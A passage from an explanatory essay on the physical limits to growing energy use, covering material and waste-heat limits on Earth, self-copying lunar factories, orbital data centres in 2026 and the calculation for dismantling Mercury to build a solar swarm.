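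Caesium would run short first, at about 60 terawatts, and iodine at about 70, both before the second doubling of energy use is complete. Neither looks like a lasting obstacle. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and only the light-absorbing layer needs caesium, so engineers should be able to find a recipe without it. Reserves of tin and nickel would run out near 500 terawatts.

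Based on the table, copper would probably become a problem before panels cover most of the land, which is earlier than Binder expects. A grid of about 1.1 petawatts would use up all copper reserves, and a grid of 1.7 petawatts would use up all the listed resources with panels on little more than a quarter of the land. Aluminium would have to replace copper well before the grid reached its full size.

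The amounts in the table also cover building the grid only once, and its parts are meant to last only a year. Once growth slows, recycling plants have to process the whole stock of iodine, tin and nickel every year. Losing 5 percent each time would use up as much material in 20 years as the original grid contained. A grid near its maximum size would therefore need either very good recycling or longer-lasting panels.

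The figure of 6 petawatts is generous because it assumes that all 150 million square kilometres of land would produce the sunny-site average of 40 watts per square metre. Much of that land is cloudy or close to the poles, and people and other species live on most of the rest. Generating 1.2 petawatts, six doublings above present energy use, would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa.

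### Waste heat

Fusion reactors would need far less land, but like any other power source they produce heat. The Earth absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight, or 238 watts per square metre of its surface, and radiates the same amount back to space. If industry releases new heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a little warming sheds a lot of heat.

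Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance. Their formula amounts to

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), F is the absorbed sunlight and Q the new heat, both in watts per square metre. If Q is 1 percent of F, industry is releasing 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1.2 petawatts in all. The bracket then comes to 0.0025, and the planet warms by about 0.7 °C.

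The real warming would be larger because the formula ignores feedbacks. For example, a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8 °C of warming. For comparison, Balbi and Lingam cite 2.7 watts per square metre for the greenhouse effect of human emissions so far, and 0.04 for today's waste heat.

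| New heat | Doublings above present energy use | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Rough warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 PW | 6 | 2.4 | 0.7 °C | 2 °C |
| 2.5 PW | 7 | 5 | 1.5 °C | 4 °C |
| 5 PW | 8 | 10 | 3 °C | 8 °C |
| 10 PW | 9 | 20 | 6 °C | 15 °C |

This warming would add to greenhouse warming. The figures at the bottom of the last column are the least reliable, because the planet would be far outside the range that climate scientists have studied closely. But the table shows that the limit would arrive abruptly, since an industry could go from causing a climate problem about as large as today's to a far worse one in two doublings. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C might make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and other work suggesting that 12 °C would make large areas uninhabitable for mammals like us.

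Climate simulations support the general size of these effects. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, added waste heat to a climate model and found no significant warming at present levels, but 0.4 to 0.9 °C over whole continents in a scenario for 2100 where waste heat averaged only 0.19 watts per square metre globally. Industry concentrates its heat where people live, so some regions would suffer while the global average was still low. The Netherlands already released 4.2 watts per square metre in 2005, according to Flanner's slides. When Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against the simulation for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with the simulation's 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

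At ordinary growth rates, waste heat would warm the Earth by about 3 °C within a few hundred years, according to *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). If energy use doubled every year, the same warming would take seven or eight years.

### Which energy sources add heat

Fossil fuels and nuclear power, including fusion, release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so almost all of it counts as new heat. This heat would stop the growth of fusion power on Earth long before fuel ran out. The oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use, to last 25 billion years at present energy consumption and about 400 million years at 1.2 petawatts, based on an estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

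Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate AI energy demand that grows by 15 percent a year and uses up all the deuterium by 2200, but the simulation leaves out heat. They calculate separately that the oceans would boil after about 14 doublings of present energy use. When the deuterium ran out, consumption would be more than 100,000 times the level that would boil them. The boiling calculation assumes the Earth starts at −18 °C, its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 15 °C removes about one doubling. Either way, people would want to stop increasing energy use much earlier.

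Power beamed down from collectors in space also adds heat to the Earth, since that sunlight would otherwise have missed it. The collectors could supply industry on the ground with more energy than the Earth could get rid of as heat, which is a good reason to move factories and computers into space along with the power plants.

Solar panels on the ground are different, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. If the ground reflects a share A of the sunlight, the panel reflects a share B, and the panel turns a share η into electricity, then each watt of electricity comes with

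(A − B) / η

watts of extra heat. Balbi and Lingam consider perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels on a planet that reflects 30 percent of its light, which gives 0.3 watts. They call this a lower bound, and real panels could do much worse. A panel with 20 percent efficiency that reflects 10 percent of the light, laid on a desert that reflects 35 percent, adds 1.25 watts of heat for every watt of electricity. That is more than the one watt that a perfectly efficient fusion plant would add, though less than a fusion plant with an ordinary steam turbine. On grassland that reflects 20 percent, the same panel adds half a watt, and on dark forest or open ocean it adds almost nothing. Panels could also reflect the infrared light that they can't use. Ground solar can therefore avoid most of the heat problem, but the sunniest and emptiest places are the worst for it unless engineers design the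 panels with heat in mind.

Deliberately cooling the planet would allow industry to release more heat. Reflecting 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs would offset 1.2 petawatts. Offsetting the heat from eight doublings would require reflecting about 4 percent, and each further doubling would double that share. A sunshade in orbit could do this, but anyone able to build one could probably also start moving industry off the planet.

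### Whether ecological damage would bind first

The philosopher and economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath (2025) argues in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that growth would have to stop much earlier, for two main reasons. First, computers must use energy and give off heat, and gains in efficiency tend to increase total energy use. Second, faster growth leads people to replace products sooner, so the economy takes more material from the environment and returns more waste. The economy is already pressing against planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable.

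The first reason shows that computation always uses energy, but not that its energy use is close to any limit. Waste heat would have to grow almost 70-fold just to match the warming effect of human greenhouse gas emissions so far. The argument about materials is stronger. An economy five times the size of today's that used copper as ours does would need another 3.2 billion tonnes of it. At the grades in Binder's table, that means mining roughly a trillion tonnes of ore, which would take about 200 years at the present rate. A fast-growing economy would do it in two or three years. Arndt and Philibert find that mining now plays a relatively small part in land use, water consumption and loss of biodiversity, but its effects would be much larger if it grew many times over. The solar panels would take up far more land than the mines.

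Ecological damage would therefore become severe several doublings before growth reached the limits set by heat or land, perhaps at the second or third doubling. It might not stop growth, because robots don't need forests or fish and could keep working in a climate that killed most mammals. It would limit the economy only if people valued what was being lost and had the power to protect it. This is partly true of heat as well, since machines pursuing only output could continue past the two degrees of warming that is a limit for people, to perhaps ten doublings or more.

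### The number of doublings

Energy use could double roughly six to eight times while keeping the Earth habitable. The limit is about six doublings if the energy comes from fusion or from space, and about eight if it comes from solar panels that cover all the land and add very little heat. Shulman is somewhat more optimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that the Earth might sustain the use of 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, which would be nine or ten doublings. That would require panels much better than Binder's, or panels on the oceans as well.

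These differences hardly change the larger picture, because even a fourfold error is only two doublings. About 36 to 38 of the 44 doublings would have to happen in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth, which amounts to 31 doublings. There are at least five more because industry on Earth could use only about 3 percent of the sunlight the planet receives.

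## Moving self-copying industry into space

Industry in space would have to start with whatever rockets can carry, because steel mills and chip plants can't be moved there. The best-known design for a seed, a small set of machines that can build the rest, runs on 1.7 megawatts. It would have to double about 24 times to match humanity's present energy use, and 68 times to match the Sun's output. The estimate of 36 to 38 doublings in space assumes instead that industry there would start at the size it had reached on Earth.

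Launching more seeds would reduce the number of doublings needed in space, since each doubling of the mass launched saves one. SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket is designed to carry about 150 tonnes to low orbit, and in the fastest scenario in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) it flies more than 10,000 times in a year. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, assume that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires four kilograms in low orbit. At that ratio, 10,000 flights could land 375,000 tonnes, or 3,750 seeds of 100 tonnes each, which would save 12 of the 68 doublings. If industry on Earth grew a hundredfold and launched a hundred times as much, that would save six or seven more, leaving about 50 to happen in space.

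### The energy needed to leave

The least energy that can free a kilogram from a body's gravity is

E = v² / 2

where v is the escape speed, the speed at which an object leaves without falling back.

| Starting point | Escape speed | Least energy per kilogram | Sunlight, compared with the Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 63 megajoules | 1 |
| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9 megajoules | 6.7 times |
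| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 megajoules | 1 |
| Asteroid 1 km across | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 joules | About a seventh, in the main belt |

Rockets use much more energy than this, because most of what they lift is fuel. Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen to put 150 tonnes into low orbit, which uses roughly 330 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. The Moon has no air, so an electric track called a mass driver could throw cargo from its surface into space. With a perfectly efficient track, the seed's 1.7 megawatts could launch 100 tonnes, the seed's own mass, in two days.

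Asteroids are easy to leave but hard to reach. Metzger and colleagues estimate that a spacecraft needs speed changes totalling 9.5 km/s to reach Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Mercury is harder to leave than the Moon, but it gets far more sunlight and is close to where a swarm could orbit.

### Launching collectors or launching a factory

Forethought estimates that solar arrays like those on SpaceX's newest Starlink satellites weigh 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of steady power. One kilogram supplies 57 watts, and in a little over two months it generates as much energy as was in the rocket fuel used to launch it. The number of flights is a much bigger problem. Matching humanity's present energy use of 20 terawatts would take 350 million tonnes of arrays, or 2.3 million Starship flights. Forethought also assumes that the arrays last only five years. With 10,000 flights a year,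 the arrays could never supply more than about 0.4 terawatts, 2 percent of present use, because at that point every flight would be carrying replacements for worn-out arrays.

A self-copying factory on the Moon starts with less power than solar arrays of the same launch mass, but it can overtake them. Landing a 100-tonne seed factory requires putting 400 tonnes into low Earth orbit, and the same mass of arrays would supply 23 megawatts immediately. The factory's capacity would pass that after four doublings. This would take eight years if capacity doubled every two years, or forty if it doubled every ten, by which time the arrays would have needed replacing eight times.

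### NASA's lunar factory of 1980

The 1.7-megawatt seed comes from a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The seed lands on the Moon and unpacks into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig around the edge and take soil to a chemical plant, which uses hydrofluoric acid to separate the elements. Other machines cast parts and cut them with lasers, and robots assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the factory makes 100 tonnes of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

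The team assumed the one-year copying time, then estimated that it would require between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery. It was therefore at least plausible that a factory could weigh as much as it produced in a year. But the one year counts only working time. The study's growth table uses two calendar years per doubling, presumably because the solar cells produce no power during the two-week lunar night. At that pace, 68 doublings would take 136 years.

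Growth is faster if all the factories work together on each new copy, because each copy then starts work sooner. Output then rises 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. After ten working years, the factories would make 1.2 million tonnes a year, compared with 51,200 tonnes if each worked only on its own copy.

The team also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of product to reach full closure. Machinery with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, nearly all of it to get the rarest elements. The team's own design uses only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for 90 percent closure. Earlier studies had stopped at 90 to 96 percent, with the remaining "vitamin parts", such as chips and ball bearings, coming from Earth.

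The 1980 team wanted to make those parts on the Moon as well. According to Freitas and Merkle, the seed included a 7-tonne chip plant that used 20 kilowatts. This now looks like the weakest part of the design, since one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the whole seed. A plant for older chips wouldn't need such machines, but it would still depend on very pure chemicals and many specialised tools.

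### A smaller seed that improves in stages

Metzger and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, avoid this problem at first with a factory that cannot copy itself. Their first payload weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Together they turn about 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts.

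The second generation is worse than the first: it is made of crude alloys and weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work, somewhat like machinery from the 1700s. Later generations improve on it, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 percent in the third generation to 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the sixth. Every chip comes from Earth until the fifth generation. By then the Moon has its own lithography machines, which make chips that are cruder than Earth's but good enough for the work there.

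With two years per generation, the plan has two main versions:

| | Factories at full speed | Factories at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass landed from Earth | 41 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| Industry at the end | Up to 40,000 tonnes | 156 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots at the end | Up to 100,000 | 60 |

Industry could then roughly triple every year and pass the energy use of the United States in another 11 years. The results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. Commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, while the plan assumes about 0.5. At the slower speed, one generation could take ten years to make the next, though casting parts in printed moulds would be much quicker. The results also depend on sunlight, which would let the factory run 70 percent of the time at some peaks near the lunar poles. If it could run only 40 percent of the time, the final industry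 would be less than a tenth as large.

The plan's lunar stage needs only robots that can learn from reward and punishment about as well as a mouse, which looks like a modest requirement today. The manufacturing requirements look harder to meet. The model tracks masses, power and production times, but it can't show whether crude lunar alloys would make a durable bearing or whether robots could build a lithography machine.

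Most of the cost is also in developing the machines and paying people to operate them from Earth, which Metzger and colleagues exclude. A later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that developing the industry and a crewed lunar outpost together would cost less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partners.

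*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes a similar approach for an asteroid. A few modern robots would build simple tools and solar furnaces using methods from the first industrial revolution. Without those tools, even thousands of robots would need many centuries to build a large habitat.

### Motors, electronics and help from Earth

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is trying to make the parts that nearly all machines share. Excavators, pumps and 3D printers consist mostly of electric motors and the electronics that control them, so a printer that could make motors and electronics could make most of a factory. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) argues from this work that self-copying machines are close.

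The experiments are still at an early stage. In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) printed the parts of a motor separately and assembled them by hand. The motor ran poorly because they could not pack its wire coils tightly enough. They also used materials from Earth, making the rotor from a commercial plastic filled with iron particles and the coils from copper, which is extremely scarce on the Moon.

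Ellery's 2022 review, *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?*, concludes that making transistors there is not feasible and proposes vacuum tubes, which early computers used. Tubes need only a few materials, mainly glass, nickel, tungsten and the alloy Kovar. An ordinary computer made of tubes would be enormous. *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources* gives the example of ENIAC, a 1940s computer with almost 17,500 tubes. Ellery would therefore connect the tubes in simple neural networks. The Carleton team has steered a small rover with a trial neural network, according to *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*. Tubes might therefore control a motor or a pump, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so the AI that runs the factory would still need chips from Earth.

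Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, accepts this dependence. Full self-copying might need technology from later centuries, so Shubov proposes a factory that makes its own simple machines and imports the most complicated ones. If the factory were on the Moon, people on Earth would operate it, with a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. Metzger and colleagues think operators could do even fine work despite this delay by moving a virtual copy of the robot, which the real robot would then imitate. The delay for Mercury is roughly 10 to 25 minutes, so Shubov would send astronauts there. In both cases the number of people must grow with the factory, which limits growth unless AI takes over their work.

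Growth could continue for a long time before the need to import chips limited it. If lunar industry made 99.9 percent of its machinery by weight, importing the 375,000 tonnes a year from the earlier example would be enough for 375 million tonnes of new machinery a year. That is about 22 doublings above the output of NASA's first seed. Metzger and colleagues expected chips to become too expensive to launch within a few decades, but they assumed launch prices of about $10,000 a kilogram.

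### What the Moon, Mercury and asteroids lack

Lunar soil is rich in the main structural elements. In the dark plains, it averages 41 percent oxygen, 20 percent silicon, 13 percent iron and 7 percent aluminium, according to Freitas and Gilbreath. Carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, which industry needs for plastics, rubber, solvents and water, each make up about a hundredth of a percent or less. Even with perfect extraction, a kilogram of carbon would take almost 10 tonnes of soil, a kilogram of hydrogen 18 tonnes and a kilogram of copper 69 tonnes.

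Process chemicals must be recycled almost completely. The 1980 factory depends on hydrofluoric acid, but a tonne of soil contains only 174 grams of fluorine. If the plant lost more than that for each tonne it processed, it would eventually run out of fluorine.

Ice near the lunar poles would help greatly in the early stages. Spacecraft have detected water there, along with carbon and nitrogen compounds that Metzger and colleagues plan to make into plastics. But the ice is limited, so they want industry to move on to the asteroids as soon as possible. Asteroids have water, carbon and metals, but a factory in the main belt would need about seven times the solar collector area to get the same power as at Earth's distance from the Sun. Materials also vary by region, so industry there would need long supply routes.

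Mercury has plenty of sunlight and rock but less iron near the surface. Shubov puts its soil at 0.6 to 1.7 percent iron, 8 to 17 percent magnesium, 5 to 10 percent aluminium and 1 to 3 percent graphite. The graphite could supply carbon for smelting. Craters near the poles hold at least 9 billion tonnes of ice, which contains about a billion tonnes of hydrogen. That is enough to start an industry but very little for one large enough to take the planet apart.

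Engineers have tried only a few of the necessary steps outside a laboratory. In 2008 and 2010, Metzger's team and its partners tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. MOXIE, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover, made oxygen from carbon dioxide in the Martian air (Space Settlement Progress, *An architecture for in situ production of bioplastics to build habitats*). These tests are useful steps towards making fuel and breathable air, but a factory also has to make metal, parts and machines.

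Lunar manufacturing is still at the planning stage. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* summarises a field guide that describes 2025 to 2030 as an "Exploration Age" of one-off, government-backed missions with little infrastructure.

### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Space industry has advanced further in computing, though on a very small scale. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October 2026 with four of its own AI chips, which together have about as much computing power as one server. The chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Forethought reports that a Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 working satellites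 and has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit.

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a much larger SpaceX project, Starmind, with up to a million data-centre satellites. Amazon's Kuiper Systems, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it, and the objections included the risk of collisions and of failures to dispose of old satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX must also file a final debris plan before placing any of the satellites above 600 kilometres.

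SpaceX's own target is earlier. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in August that the first satellites would launch in late 2027 and reach "significant scale" in 2028 (insider.gr, 2026, *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*). Nvidia has since shown the computer it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). In November, Jewett (2026) reported in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* that Google had booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket for its next satellites.

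Each SpaceX satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, so the full million would generate at most 250 gigawatts. That would power an enormous amount of computing, but it is only about an eightieth of humanity's present energy use. Because the satellites would all be built in factories on Earth, they would do little by themselves to start self-copying industry in space.

### Whether computing will move to orbit

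Forethought concludes that orbital data centres could compete with those on Earth if launches became much cheaper. A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and produces 3 to 5 times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. The table shows Forethought's estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years. Each estimate includes $25.6 billion for the computing equipment.

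| Location | Launch price per kilogram | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | None | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas power | None | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, conservative case | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, middle case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Launches cost about $1,500 a kilogram when Forethought wrote in May 2026. SpaceX would have to fly each Starship booster and upper stage about ten times to reach $100 a kilogram, and about 25 times to reach $50. It had already caught and reflown a booster. In November it also caught the upper stage, although the booster had exploded a day earlier. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports that a Vulcan rocket failed the same month, destroying 40 Amazon satellites.

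Many engineers consider heat the main difficulty. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it can only radiate it. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) says this takes massive radiators. Forethought calculates that a panel at 40 °C can shed 866 watts per square metre from its two sides. Saxena's figure of 13,000 square feet per megawatt is almost the same, at about 830 watts per square metre. Radiators would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost if they could shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, but nobody has flown radiators this good at this scale.

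SpaceX's satellite has 110 square metres of radiator, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At 40 °C, the radiator could shed only about 95 kilowatts of heat. To shed the full 250 kilowatts, it would have to run at well over 100 °C, hotter than the chips can tolerate without slowing down. The satellite may use much less than its peak power most of the time, or it may use a heat pump, but the published figures do not yet show that SpaceX has solved the cooling problem.

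Repair is a less obvious difficulty and may be more expensive. In one large cluster on Earth, about 9 percent of chips failed each year and technicians replaced them. Without replacements, the same failure rate in orbit would remove 38 percent of the computing power in five years. A reader objected in *Will we really put data centers in space?* that failures might be more common in space, and that Forethought's model writes off chips over the same period in both places, although those on the ground could stay in use for longer. The objection is reasonable, because the middle case is only 5 percent cheaper than the best option on Earth. The consultancy BCG puts the cost in orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on the ground today and doubts that orbit will ever compete on price.

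Links between satellites are also much slower than the cables inside a data centre. This hardly matters for answering users' questions, but it makes training large models difficult. Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could plausibly go there during the 2030s. That forecast assumes AI does not transform the economy first. Forethought's slow scenario, with about 4 gigawatts launched in 2031, fits the current state of the hardware better than its fast one, which has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030.

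If orbital computing brought launch prices down to $100 a kilogram, launch cost would no longer be an obstacle to a lunar factory. Putting the 400 tonnes needed for a NASA-sized seed into low orbit would cost about $40 million, compared with $4 billion at the prices Metzger and colleagues used. The lander and the factory would cost far more than the launch.

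## Building the swarm: the calculation for taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for getting the material to build the collectors is to take Mercury apart. The usual estimate is that machines could do this in 31 years. It comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) and builds on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. Armstrong and Sandberg were studying how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, using a Dyson swarm for power.

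The calculation is in the March 2013 preprint. One reader reported that the version in the journal *Acta Astronautica* reduces the eight-page section containing it to a single paragraph. That reader may have seen only the publisher's free preview, so the preprint is the safer source for the numbers.

### The assumptions and the result

The plan relies on a feedback loop. Collectors in orbit send power to Mercury, machines there use it to launch more rock, and the rock becomes more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions.

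1. The first power comes from one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight that collectors catch reaches the machines on Mercury as useful power.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing rock, or is lost.
4. Turning rock into a collector in the right orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is good enough for collectors.

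They found the weight of the collectors by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of a sphere at Mercury's average distance from the Sun:

0.5 × 3.30 × 10^23 kg / 4.21 × 10^22 m² = 3.92 kg per square metre

This would be a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That thickness is based on how much material the planet could supply, but they expected a real collector to need less because it would be mostly film about a micrometre thick on a frame of stiffer struts.

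The first square kilometre of solar collector catches 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3 gigawatts of power, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes to launching material. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury, so the machines can launch 33 kilograms a second. If they refine the rock first and launch only the useful half, they send up enough for another square kilometre of collector every 33 hours. In the five years before the first new collector starts work, the original one powers the launch of enough material for about 1,300 more square kilometres.

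On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg find that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. Repeating the calculation with an allowance for the planet's weakening gravity supports their arithmetic. It gives 31.3 years if the machines launch only the useful half of the rock, and 35 years if they must launch the waste too.

However, the 31 years end when the last useful rock leaves Mercury. Nearly all the material is launched in the last five of those years and has yet to become collectors, so only about 0.3 percent of the swarm is working at that point. The full swarm would be ready after about 36 years.

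### Why the delay matters most

Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings. This is 11 more than the 44 needed to grow from humanity's present energy use, because a square kilometre at Mercury catches only about a two-thousandth of that energy. The average doubling time is about seven months over 31 years, or nearly eight over the full 36 years.

Some later discussions have mistaken the five-year construction lag for the doubling time. If the swarm doubled every five years, 55 doublings would take about 275 years rather than 31. The same mistake makes estimates for faster scenarios too short. One commenter reasoned that cutting the "doubling time" from five years to one month would shrink the 31 years to about six months, but 55 doublings at one month each take more than four and a half years.

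The doubling time can be much shorter than the lag because each collector supplies enough energy to build many others in the time it takes a new one to start work. For the same reason, shortening the lag speeds up growth far more than improving the collectors does, as with factories on Earth. The table ignores the heat problem discussed below.

| Change to the assumptions | Time until the full swarm is working |
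|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| Start with 1,000 square kilometres of panels | 30 years |
| One-tenth as much power for lifting | 55 years |
| Collectors 500 times lighter | 20 years |
| Lag of six months instead of five years | 5.5 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. That holds for the efficiencies and the starting size, where even a tenfold error changes the answer by less than a factor of two, but not for the five years, which they chose mainly because it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

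The lag also has to cover a lot of work that the calculation leaves out, because the calculation tracks energy but not machines. By the end, the launchers must throw about 5 × 10^15 kilograms off the planet every second, more than a billion times the rate at which people now extract materials of every kind. This would require building mines, refineries and launchers, most of which would operate for only a year or two. Sandberg has said that the harder problem is deciding how many of each machine to build and when, and that he would like to see someone model it in detail.

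### The heat problem

As on Earth, the planet would have to radiate away the heat that its industry produces. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates

P = σAT⁴

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* applies this formula to the Sun's whole output. Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate that much.

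The 31-year schedule never uses that much power, because few of the collectors are working when the last rock leaves Mercury. By then Mercury is receiving about 4 × 10^23 watts, a thousandth of the Sun's output. But temperature depends on the fourth root of power, so even a thousandth of the power heats Mercury to about 17,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, and the most heat-resistant material the post lists melts at about 4,000, so the schedule fails as written.

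A slower schedule could keep the planet cooler. The post assumes that half of the energy lifts rock and half becomes heat, so the surface temperature also limits the lifting power. Removing the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which gives these times:

| Surface temperature | Heat that Mercury can radiate | Time to remove the whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 W | 13,000 years |
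| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 W | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 W | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 W | 53 years |

Even these times are optimistic. If only a tenth of the energy lifts rock, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, each joule of lifting comes with nine joules of heat instead of one, and the 840 years become about 7,600. The planet also has less surface to radiate from as it shrinks, which lengthens the time by another two-thirds. But some of the heat comes from processing rock, and machines could do part of that in orbit.

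Growth would be normal until Mercury reached its heat limit. On the original schedule, the surface would reach 2,000 kelvin after about 23 years, when less than a millionth of the swarm was working. After that, extra collectors would not help launch rock any faster.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers several ways around this limit. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would not work for long, since heat spreads only about 25 metres through rock in a decade, and drilling to the core would be very hard. A more promising idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy passing satellite would catch it. Much of the heat would go into the satellite, which could cool away from the planet. But the catch would happen at several kilometres a second, and nobody has worked out how large the satellite must be to survive it.

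### Whether sunlight can be concentrated that much

Another critic argued in an online discussion that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make anything hotter than the source of the light, so they could never heat Mercury above about 5,800 kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's surface. The critic calculated that this limits the power to 10^15 watts. The principle is right, but the correct limit is about 4.7 × 10^21 watts, which is still only about a hundredth of what the schedule needs.

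Sandberg replied that they had meant the collectors to turn sunlight into electricity and send the power to Mercury, perhaps as microwaves, not to point mirrors at the planet. The preprint does describe mirrors, but they focus light onto generators within the swarm.

The objection doesn't apply to a generator, which turns part of the sunlight into work and releases the rest as heat into space. Work can heat something to any temperature, as an electric arc does. Mirrors alone can't heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin, which rules out the blog post's suggestion of shining light on Mercury until the planet evaporated. At that temperature the average iron atom moves at about 1.5 kilometres a second, but it would need to move at 4.3 kilometres a second to escape.

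### Lighter collectors

Using far less material is a better answer to the heat problem. A film of iron one micrometre thick weighs 7.9 grams per square metre, about 1/500 of the original figure. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would then weigh 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, or 0.1 percent of the planet. The table shows how long it would take to lift enough material with Mercury's surface at 2,000 kelvin.

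| Collector | Mass per square metre | Share of Mercury lifted | Time if half the energy lifts rock | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-millimetre iron | 3.92 kg | All of it, including waste | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| Film like Binder's solar panels | 100 g | 1.3 percent | 18 years | 160 years |
| One-micrometre iron | 7.9 g | 0.1 percent | 17 months | 13 years |
| Film light enough to float on sunlight | 1.5 g | 0.02 percent | 3 months | 2.4 years |

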